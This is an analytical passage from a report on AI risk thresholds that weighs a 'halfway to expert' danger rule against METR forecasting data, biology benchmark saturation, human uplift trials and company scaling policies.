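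The length of the warning is easier to estimate than the date when it begins. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the people timed were faster or slower than METR's professionals by a typical individual difference, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months at the latest rate, which is longer than the whole warning for a threshold at half. Counting people's failed attempts as well would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent and put the crossing one or two months earlier.

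The uncertainty has been even larger for the strongest models. Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, a range of more than three and a half doublings. METR's suite had few tasks long enough to narrow the range.

Some doublings of task length may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold in that 2-to-30-minute range could give far less warning than the formula predicts. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, so the formula should work better for tasks that take hours.

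In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to every measure here. Nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each extra unit represents the same improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. If he is right, "2 points a month" is not really a speed, and no midpoint is the true halfway mark. The historical dates are unaffected, because finding when a model passed 24 percent or 4 hours only requires putting scores in order. Forecasting the next crossing also requires equal units, so a developer should trust those forecasts less than the historical dates.

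Horizons measured on tidy test tasks may also not apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so performance on real research would lag the benchmark by a year and a half even if both improved at METR's latest rate. Naam finds that the gap is widening. The gap is a good reason not to treat an eight-hour horizon as the ability to replace a researcher for a day. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where a model can often check whether a step has worked, much as it can in METR's tasks.

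### Faster progress at Anthropic

One reason to expect shorter warnings is that AI now speeds up AI research. After examining internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR staff concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is limited because Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

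The public evidence for the figure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

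The 25-point margin from the start of this section lasts 12.5 months if scores rise 2 points a month. The table assumes that biology scores speed up as much as the index did, which nobody has shown.

| Speed-up | Warning from a 25-point margin |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 11 months |
| 1.4 times | 9 months |
| 1.9 times | 6.6 months |
| 2.9 times | 4 months |

Progress could also speed up further during the warning period. Lorica reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, better models would help produce their successors sooner. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra estimates that doubling the overall rate of progress may already require AI to make researchers about ten times as fast. But she adds that each further improvement takes more work to find, so AI's help has to keep growing just to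 sustain the doubled rate.

Recognising a crossing also takes time. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but nearly four months had passed since 15 July, slightly longer than task length takes to double at METR's latest rate. A threshold at half an expert's task length would have given no usable warning over that period.

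### After models pass the experts

On many public biology tests, the warning period is over. Models exceed the expert baseline, and every leading model is past the halfway threshold, so crossing it no longer distinguishes a new model from an old one.

A test may still rank models usefully after they have outgrown its human baselines. A model at 44 percent on the VCT scores twice as high as the virologists but has more than half the test left to improve on. Epoch AI therefore did not count the VCT as saturated in 2025, although models had passed its expert baseline. In 2026 SecureBio, which developed the VCT, tested an unreleased model that beat the previous best scores on question-and-answer tests of biology.

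*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, an August 2026 RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues, looked for tasks that still distinguish between models. It found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but a "discriminating frontier" remains. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are theoretically relevant to real-world risks.

Their method, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. In a common version, the chance that a model succeeds is

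P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. How much a task helps to pin down a model's ability is proportional to P(1 − P), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time. A task that a model gets right 95 percent of the time provides about a fifth as much information, and one that it gets right 99 percent of the time about a twenty-fifth.

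An average score can hide progress on hard questions. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions that every recent model answers correctly and 20 hard ones. An older model gets 5 of the hard questions right and a newer one gets 12. The overall score rises only from 85 to 92 percent, while the score on the hard questions rises from 25 to 60 percent.

### Restarting the rule

A developer could measure new baselines on the hard questions alone. If experts get 50 percent of them right and novices 10 percent, the halfway threshold is 30 percent. In the example above, the older model scores below that threshold and the newer one scores above the experts. The rule separates the two models again, but the warning time is zero because no model scored between the threshold and the expert baseline.

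Choosing questions because models fail them has other problems. Some of those questions may be hard because their wording is unclear or the answer key is wrong, and others may have little to do with making a weapon. The RAND researchers' link to real-world risk is itself a theory. Experts may also do badly on very hard questions, which would narrow the gap so much that the 10-point floor sets the threshold, as it nearly always does on the VCT.

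Longer tasks are more like real work, but calibrating them takes a lot of expert time. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. Having three experts attempt each of 30 week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours, about two years of full-time work. If the longest tasks were four times as long as a current model's horizon, model horizons would reach that length in about seven months at the latest rate of growth, so a developer would have to start on the next suite almost as soon as it finished the last.

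Teams of experts could provide a higher baseline without new questions, but replacing the individual expert's score with a team's in the formula doesn't by itself make the rule give warning again. In the earlier example from OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, the group's consensus score of 80 percent gave a halfway threshold of 52.5 percent, which is below the typical expert's score of 57 percent. A model that had outscored the typical expert would already have crossed that threshold.

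The lower baseline has to change too. The halfway point between the single expert and the group is 68.5 percent, which leaves a margin of 11.5 points, or less than six months at 2 points a month. Unlike the original rule, that threshold measures how close a model is to replacing a team.

Models still perform below experts on work that requires judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks matter for automating AI research, and a comparable task in biology might be choosing between experimental plans. But if every model's designs are rated useless, there is no trend from which to calculate r, and nobody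 can tell whether models will reach expert level in three months or three years. To provide a warning, a new test would need partial credit or easier versions of the same task.

Restarting the rule on any of these tests also raises the threshold. A developer that continues to release models past the old line has decided that the first crossing was a false alarm. That may be correct, but the developer needs evidence of what people achieve with the models that crossed the line, which a harder test can't provide.

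## What trials with people show about danger below expert level

To confirm a halfway rule, researchers would have to show that people who get halfway to expert level with a model's help become much more able to cause harm. They could test this directly by giving the same realistic task to novices with only the internet, novices with the internet and a model, and experts. They would then repeat the test with weaker and stronger models to see whether the novices' success rises sharply near the midpoint, near expert level or somewhere else.

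No published study appears to have tested a danger threshold set at a fraction of expert performance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies of uplift and describes none of them as a test of such a threshold. Most of these studies compare people who have a model with people who don't, and have no expert group. A few report enough to estimate how far the novices got, which depended mainly on whether they were writing or working in a laboratory.

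### Written plans and questions

Early trials found little or no benefit from using a model. In a RAND experiment with models from summer 2023, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a model as well. Gupta and colleagues report no significant difference between the plans (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64 percent of the time). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Models of that period mostly still scored below experts on biology benchmarks, so these trials are some evidence that such models were not yet dangerous, but the trials were small enough to miss a moderate effect.

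By 2025 the effect on written work was large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans with a detailed rubric. The average score was 25 percent without a model, 42 percent with Sonnet 4 and 63 percent with Opus 4, each with a margin of 11 to 13 points.

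Raman and colleagues would call a 25-point rise in such a score intolerable. Opus 4 raised the score by 38 points and Sonnet 4 by 17, so only Opus 4 exceeds that limit. The trial had no expert group, but even if experts had scored 100, the midpoint would be 62.5, which the Opus 4 users just reached. If experts had scored lower, the Opus 4 users would have been past the midpoint. The Sonnet 4 users would have been past it only if experts scored below 59.

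Anthropic judged the result by ratios instead. It considered the risk acceptable if the model multiplied scores by no more than 2.8, and significantly higher if the factor was 5 or more. Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53 and Sonnet 4 by 1.70. With a control score of 25 percent, a factor of 2.8 gives 70 percent, a looser limit than the midpoint. Epoch AI pointed out that a factor of 5 would require a score of 125 percent, which is possible only if the scale goes above 100. Opus 4 was therefore over the Berkeley limit but under Anthropic's. Anthropic still released it with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

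Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. A plan can earn 63 percent of the marks and still have no chance of working, so earning half the marks does not imply half an expert's chance of success.

Trials like this were rare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven major companies, Anthropic, with running one. Developers also choose different comparison groups. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. This design can show whether Beam adds to the danger from models already available. But it can't show how close either model brings a novice to expert level, because two equally dangerous models would produce similar results whatever level the novices reached.

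The best figures for the halfway rule come from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Some of the tests also had scores from experts who had the internet but no AI.

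On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet and 27.7 percent with the models, while experts scored 22.2 percent. With the 10-point floor, the halfway threshold is 15.1 percent, so novices with the models exceeded both the threshold and the expert score. They also exceeded both on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where novices scored 10.4 percent with the internet and 41.3 percent with the models, experts scored 31 percent, and the halfway threshold is 20.7 percent.

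These results are weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. Only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, took the multiple-choice and short written tests, alternating between tasks with the models and tasks without them. The other 47 did the programming and longer design tasks, usually one each. The headline result, that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", appears to be a ratio of odds. Zhang and colleagues put overall accuracy at about 5 percent without the models and just over 17 percent with them, about three and a half times as high.

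On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 25.3 percent, below the experts' 32.5 percent, although the best model scored 49.2 percent on its own. Another exception was a long virology design task in which all the novices received the key research paper. Those without models scored 58.2 percent and those with models scored 53.4 percent, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search the literature. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding information. However, they also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions for this task.

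### Expert-level plans without material uplift

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger study of written plans, with 527 people. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Each wrote a fictional attack plan involving a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had an unreleased model. A third group wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model on a second day. Sixty-seven specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

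Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10 percent of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. The required rise is smaller than the Berkeley paper's 25 points, but a model that helps with only one kind of plan would not meet the criteria. In at least one field, the model significantly raised scores for one kind of plan and significantly lowered them for the other.

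Specialists also rated whether the assisted work contained instruction at or above the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate.

| Type of weapon | Assisted work rated at expert level or above | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The chemical and radiological figures are almost identical, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A rating of expert-level instruction was therefore a poor guide to whether the model improved on what people could do with the internet. Gupta and colleagues rated only the assisted plans this way, so nobody knows how often unaided plans would have received the same rating.

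They also compared the specialists' estimates of success with the record of past plots. The threshold for biological weapons was a 26 percent chance of delivering a weapon, because attackers had used an agent in 23 of 89 known plots. For radiological weapons it was 7 percent, based on 3 of 42 plots. The specialists gave the assisted biological plans a 7 percent chance of success, well below the biological threshold but high enough to meet the radiological one. Basing the threshold on past success therefore makes it loosest where attackers have succeeded most often, which is hard to justify as a limit on harm. Amazon's researchers, who led the study, added safeguards against the radiological uplift and found in a retest that the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

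### In the laboratory

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. Over about three days, they had to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

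Three of the five people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about 26 percent of the time. Four of the five with the model had succeeded after a second attempt. The paper reports a total of three successes in the control group by then, but its account of the attempts adds up to two. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, so neither group's result shows what novices can do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues treat the study as a pilot and think observing how people use a model is more useful than seeking statistical significance.

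The largest laboratory trial came from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. One of the researchers explains in a post for METR (2026) that o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. They had turned off the models' safety filters. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

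The main measure was whether participants completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with the models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The models helped most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with them and 55.3 percent without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. Leaving out people who attended less can bias the comparison, although 64 people remained in each group.

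| Task | Participants | Success or score without a model | Success or score with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for acquiring a biological weapon (Claude Opus 4) | 8–10 per group | 25% | 63% |
| Written virology questions (VCT) | 10 | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Protein production, first attempt | 10 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Growing cells | 153 | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 6.6% | 5.2% |

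Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so some might have finished in a longer trial.

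But the trial was large enough to detect the kind of rise the halfway rule is about. From the counts above, a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in completing all three tasks runs from about 10 points worse with the models to 7 points better. The Berkeley rule requires a rise of at least 10 points, so the models did not take novices past its threshold on the whole sequence, no matter how well experts would have done.

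The result for growing cells is less clear. If experts succeed 95 percent of the time, the midpoint is about 75 percent, and the group with the models reached 68.8 percent, plus or minus roughly 10 points. Among regular attenders, the group with the models was just past the midpoint of about 79 percent. Raman and colleagues consider a model intolerable if it crosses the threshold at any relevant stage, so under their rule this one task could matter more than the failure to complete all three.

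### Why novices gain less in the laboratory

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The Active Site trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues used largely the same models, so comparing them is reasonably fair in that respect. But the participants and tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the laboratory.

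Hands-on skill is one likely reason. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows how to handle cells more clearly than text does. Over the eight weeks, people with the models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more confident that a model would have helped. The Los Alamos researchers saw a related problem in early sessions, when a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

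Novices may also be bad at getting the right help from models. Experts write most benchmark questions, and they use technical terms and select the relevant facts, which novices may not be able to do. In the Active Site trial, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Participants with access to the models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, and 40 percent never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Better training in how to use the models might help, although participants who used them more did not do better at growing cells.

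The equipment, by contrast, made the participants' work easier than a real attacker's would be. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, so participants did not have to buy anything, build a workspace or avoid attention. It also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Even a clear benefit from AI in such a trial would not show that a novice could complete a weapon. Epoch AI notes that sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons emphasise both infrastructure and hands-on skill. It also reports the counterarguments that many people already have access to laboratories and that virologists don't rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles.

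Short trials may understate the danger, because a determined attacker could practise for years and keep trying after failures that would end a study. The attacker would also have a stronger motive than a participant paid by the hour.

The models in the Active Site trial were out of date by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, eight months after the trial began. At METR's latest rate, the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles more than twice in that time, but nobody knows whether help with laboratory work improves as fast. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that a repeat of the trial in 2026 would find a success rate of 7 percent with models, rising to 11 percent by 2030. The same people had badly overestimated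 the first result, with a median forecast of 27 percent overall and 40 percent among the virologists, who did worst.

### Calibrating cheap tests against expensive ones

A developer can't run an eight-week trial for every new model, so the results are useful partly for judging quicker tests. Epoch AI examined the biological evaluations of eight companies in 2025 and concluded that low benchmark scores are reassuring but high ones are "highly ambiguous". The Active Site result supports this, because the models that outperformed virologists on written questions did not help more novices finish the core tasks. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 were largely justified, because the danger was plausible and the available tests could not rule it out.

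*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett et al., 2024) proposes testing a range of models on both public benchmarks and closed red-team evaluations, then checking how closely the scores correlate, to learn what a high benchmark score means. If the correlation is strong, developers could set the threshold at the benchmark score where red teams begin to find that models give serious help. That score might be 40 percent of the way to expert level or far above it.

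No published study appears to have compared the results of cheap tests with those of human trials across a wide range of models. Anthropic's system card allows a limited comparison, because the company ran several cheap tests on three models that it also put through its planning trial.

| Model | Factor by which planning scores rose | Weapons questions on which the model beat experts | Score on a long virology task |
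|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | 18 of 33 | Below 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 17 of 33 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 17 of 33 | 0.83 |

The questions about biological weapons did not distinguish the models, although Opus 4 helped people far more than the others did. Anthropic considers these questions an unreliable test because people grade the answers. The VCT did little better, since all three models exceeded the expert baseline and Sonnet 4 scored below the older Sonnet 3.7. The long virology task, in which a model works through many connected steps, ranked the models in the same order as the planning trial. With only three models, this is weak evidence, because a random ordering would match one time in six. Anthropic's testing with people also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one.

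Amazon's results add a case in which a high benchmark score was a false alarm. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 29 percent on the VCT, above the virologists' 22.1 percent. Yet an uplift study with nearly 800 participants placed it below the company's risk threshold for biological weapons. The model scored 24 percent on BioLP-bench, which is about halfway to the expert baseline if novices would score 10 percent. This is the closest thing to a result for a model at the halfway line, and it shows no sign that danger begins there. The uplift study may be the one that Gupta and colleagues describe, so they may not be separate confirmations. Both involved the consultancy Nemesys Insights and found uplift only for radiological weapons.

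A calibration is also only as good as the expensive test it uses. Red teams and graders judge written help, so a benchmark could match their opinions closely and still fail to predict what novices do in a laboratory. Calibrating against laboratory trials would be better, but it would require results for many models. Developers have instead come to depend on people for each decision. MCNAIR, which carried out the outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that most of Anthropic's case for the model rests on the model's failure to give experts and non-experts good strategic judgement and reliable technical guidance.

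### A line at half, full or above expert level

There is little evidence that danger begins halfway to expert level on written biology tests. Novices using mid-2025 models scored above experts, and so above the halfway line, on two virology tests, but a separate group using much the same models showed no measurable gain in completing the laboratory tasks. A threshold at full expert level has the same problem. A developer could use either threshold to decide when to begin a study with people, but reaching it doesn't show that users have become able to do the laboratory work.

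Laboratory success is measured on a different scale, and a threshold set halfway up that scale might be too high. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the Active Site novices could complete the core tasks with models, 0.7 percent if 25 percent could, and 1.3 percent if half could.

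If experts completed the tasks 60 percent of the time, the midpoint between them and novices, who are at 5 percent, would be 32.5 percent. A straight line between the forecasts puts the outbreak risk there at about 0.9 percent, three times the starting figure. The risk rises fairly steadily, by roughly 0.02 percentage points for each extra point of success, so the forecasts show no level at which danger suddenly begins. Someone willing to accept an increase of 0.2 points would have to set the threshold at about 15 percent, less than a fifth of the way from novice to expert level.

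These are guesses by people who disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. The guesses still illustrate how the same fraction of expert performance could be far too strict on a written test and too lax in a laboratory.

Evidence on models well above expert level is harder to interpret. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's VCT score as 57.4 percent, more than twice the virologists' score. People who used it to write a virology protocol still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, and none produced a complete protocol. The average had been 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6, so better models did not always lead to fewer errors. *CB Threat Models*, from the same summary, describes a second trial involving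 a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders judged no plan to be both highly improved by the model and realistic to carry out. Participants in Anthropic's trials were biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise, so novices would probably have done worse.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model had not yet reached the company's threshold for novel ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Trials with novices can't test this, because such groups already employ people with the skills that novices lack.

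A direct test of the halfway rule would not need many more novices than Active Site recruited. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without a model and experts succeed 60 percent of the time, the midpoint is about 33 percent. About 45 people per group would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise to that level. The test would also need experts attempting the same tasks under the same conditions, and several models of different strengths, all recent enough for the result to matter when the trial ends.

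## Thresholds below expert level in company policies and regulation

Several AI companies have put thresholds below expert level in their policies, mostly as alarms. When a model crosses an alarm line, its developer has to test it more closely or start preparing safeguards. When a model crosses a stop line, which is stricter, the developer may not release it, and sometimes may not continue training it, without adequate safeguards. The halfway rule is a stop line, because Raman and colleagues call the risk from a model above it intolerable.

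A developer can justify an alarm by showing that models below it are very unlikely to be dangerous. To justify a stop line, the developer also has to show that models above it are reasonably likely to be dangerous, and nobody has shown this for the halfway rule. The table sorts the main rules by use.

| Rule | Where the line is | What follows when a model crosses it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway rule | Midway between non-experts and experts | The risk counts as intolerable | Stop line |
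| METR's "Pre-Hazard Thresholds" | Benchmark scores well below experts | Thorough testing | Alarm |
| Magic's coding line | 50 percent on a programming benchmark | Tests for dangerous abilities | Alarm |
| Anthropic's 2023 autonomy line | Half of a set of tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours | Stronger safeguards, on one reading | Disputed |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Test scores short of the dangerous level | Preparation of safeguards | Alarm |
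| Anthropic's CB-1 | Significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training | Strong safeguards | Stop line |
| Amazon's weapons threshold | Expert-level instruction that gives a non-expert material uplift | Safeguards before release | Stop line |

### METR's template

METR wrote its template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. The template leaves blanks for each developer to fill in its "Pre-Hazard Thresholds", which are scores on cheap benchmarks. These thresholds are "significantly below human expert performance" and below the scores of some earlier models.

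A developer can rely on the cheap benchmarks as long as its models stay below these thresholds, remain less capable in general than the leading models of early 2024, and have no special training on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, the developer has to run much more thorough tests. For example, it might give non-experts safe tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon, and compare their success with and without the model.

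Crossing the low threshold doesn't by itself halt development, but it can quickly lead to a halt. The developer has four weeks from the start of the thorough tests to confirm that its security is adequate for the model's abilities. If it can't, it must halt frontier development until it can. It must also halt if the tests can't rule out a dangerous ability and the required safeguards aren't ready.

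A developer that filled in the template's blanks with scores halfway between non-experts and experts would probably set the thresholds too high for METR's wording. On ProtocolQA, experts score 79 percent and GPT-4o, one of the template's reference models, scores 57.4 percent. If non-experts score 25 percent, the halfway score is 52 percent, only about 5 points below GPT-4o. If "significantly below" means at least 10 points, the threshold could be no higher than 47.4 percent, or 41 percent of the way from non-experts to experts. On BioLP-bench, a threshold 10 points below GPT-4o would be 10 percent, about a quarter of the way from non-experts to experts if non-experts score zero.

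For cyberattacks and AI research, the template lists scores for older models but none for human experts. Its example for AI research is LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8 percent. A developer can use these figures to set a threshold well below older models' scores, but it would have to measure how experts score to know how far the threshold is below expert level.

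Developers can also fill in the blanks with convenient numbers and raise them later. METR limits this by having each developer publish its scores with every release and publicly record any change to the thresholds. Every three to six months, the developer also gives an outside auditor its scores and a forecast of when its models will cross the thresholds.

### Companies that chose a number

In 2024, Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, set a threshold of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench. If a model scored higher, Magic would add a full set of tests for dangerous abilities before releasing it or developing it much further. The threshold was close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, so it compared Magic's models with those of its competitors rather than with human experts. Leading models now score far above 50 percent, so passing the threshold no longer indicates an unusual ability.

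Magic's policy also has a stop line for cyberattacks, which Jackson and colleagues include in their comparison of company thresholds. A model crosses the line if it makes finding new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert. It also crosses the line if a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

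Unlike the halfway rule, these cost figures can also be applied to expert attackers, but the threshold depends heavily on the factor chosen. If an attack normally costs an expert $1 million in labour, Magic's threshold is $100,000, while OpenAI's early proposal, a doubling of productivity, would have set it at $500,000. OpenAI later removed its figure, and Jackson and colleagues found no public explanation.

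G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a cyber threshold with no number. A model crosses it by automating powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage. Meta's policy does use a number in one threshold, which covers flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. None of these cyber thresholds is set as a fraction of the gap between novices and experts.

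### Anthropic's yellow and red lines

Anthropic has changed its use of low thresholds several times since 2023. Its early evaluations paired a red line, the ability that the company's policy treated as dangerous, with a yellow line, a lower test score above which the company could no longer rule that ability out. A member of Anthropic's staff explained that the yellow line was meant to provide a safety margin by triggering stronger safeguards before a model had definitely reached the red line.

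Anthropic's test for autonomy led to a dispute over what the company had promised. Its first policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. The policy defined those signs as succeeding at half of a set of tasks, each of which would take an expert, though not a world-class one, roughly two to eight hours. In a May 2024 report on Claude 3 Opus, the company called the same 50 percent score a yellow line.

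A critic accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its policy by turning the score that had been the threshold into a warning level below the threshold. The policy's text supported both readings. Under the main definition, reaching the score was enough to require the stronger safeguards, but another passage described the score as implementing a safety buffer, and an appendix described the five listed tasks as placeholders. The critic withdrew the accusation in October 2024, and Anthropic acknowledged the ambiguity. The dispute did not affect the release of Claude 3 Opus, which had not reached the score.

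The threshold was also lower than "half the tasks" suggests. In the 2024 tests, a task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass a task about half the time, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.52. Counting this way makes sense if a dangerous model could keep trying until it succeeded, but crossing the threshold was weak evidence that a model could do an expert's work reliably.

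The first policy also set a sixfold "buffer" between current models and a dangerous level, measured in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with gains in efficiency. Anthropic tested its models at every fourfold increase. A model that fell just short of triggering the alarm could therefore grow by a factor of 4 before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

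How long such a buffer lasts depends on the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, and the remaining factor of 1.5 lasts about two months. If the rate of progress doubled, which the company defines as two years' growth in one year, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and both periods would be half as long.

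Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine precisely how large one should be. It also turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would run more tests and speed up its preparation of safeguards, but it would no longer apply the safeguards automatically, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind didn't call for them.

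Anthropic would now argue for each model that it was far enough from the dangerous level, instead of relying on fixed test scores. It pointed out that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or be too conservative. Critics objected that outsiders could no longer check the commitment against a number. Fixed tests do go out of date, as the saturated biology benchmarks show. But the critics were right to worry about losing the outside check, because a company with a finished model and strong competitors has an incentive to conclude that the model is far enough from the dangerous level, however close it is.

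### Rule-out and rule-in scores

Anthropic continued to use numbers in individual tests. The company concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability if it scores below a rule-out score, and that the model has the ability if it scores above a rule-in score. The factors of 2.8 and 5 in the 2025 trial of weapons plans worked much like these two scores. Under METR's template, developers publish similar scores, with "early warning thresholds" for ruling an ability out and "hazardous capability indicators" for the scores they would expect from a dangerous model.

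A rule-out score can be well below expert level, because failing an easy test is enough to suggest that a model lacks the ability. The developer doesn't need to know exactly where danger begins. If a model falls between the two scores, the developer needs other evidence. Even a score on the safe side may not be enough to rule out danger. Claude Opus 4 multiplied planning scores by 2.53, but Anthropic still couldn't rule out dangerous uplift after considering all its tests.

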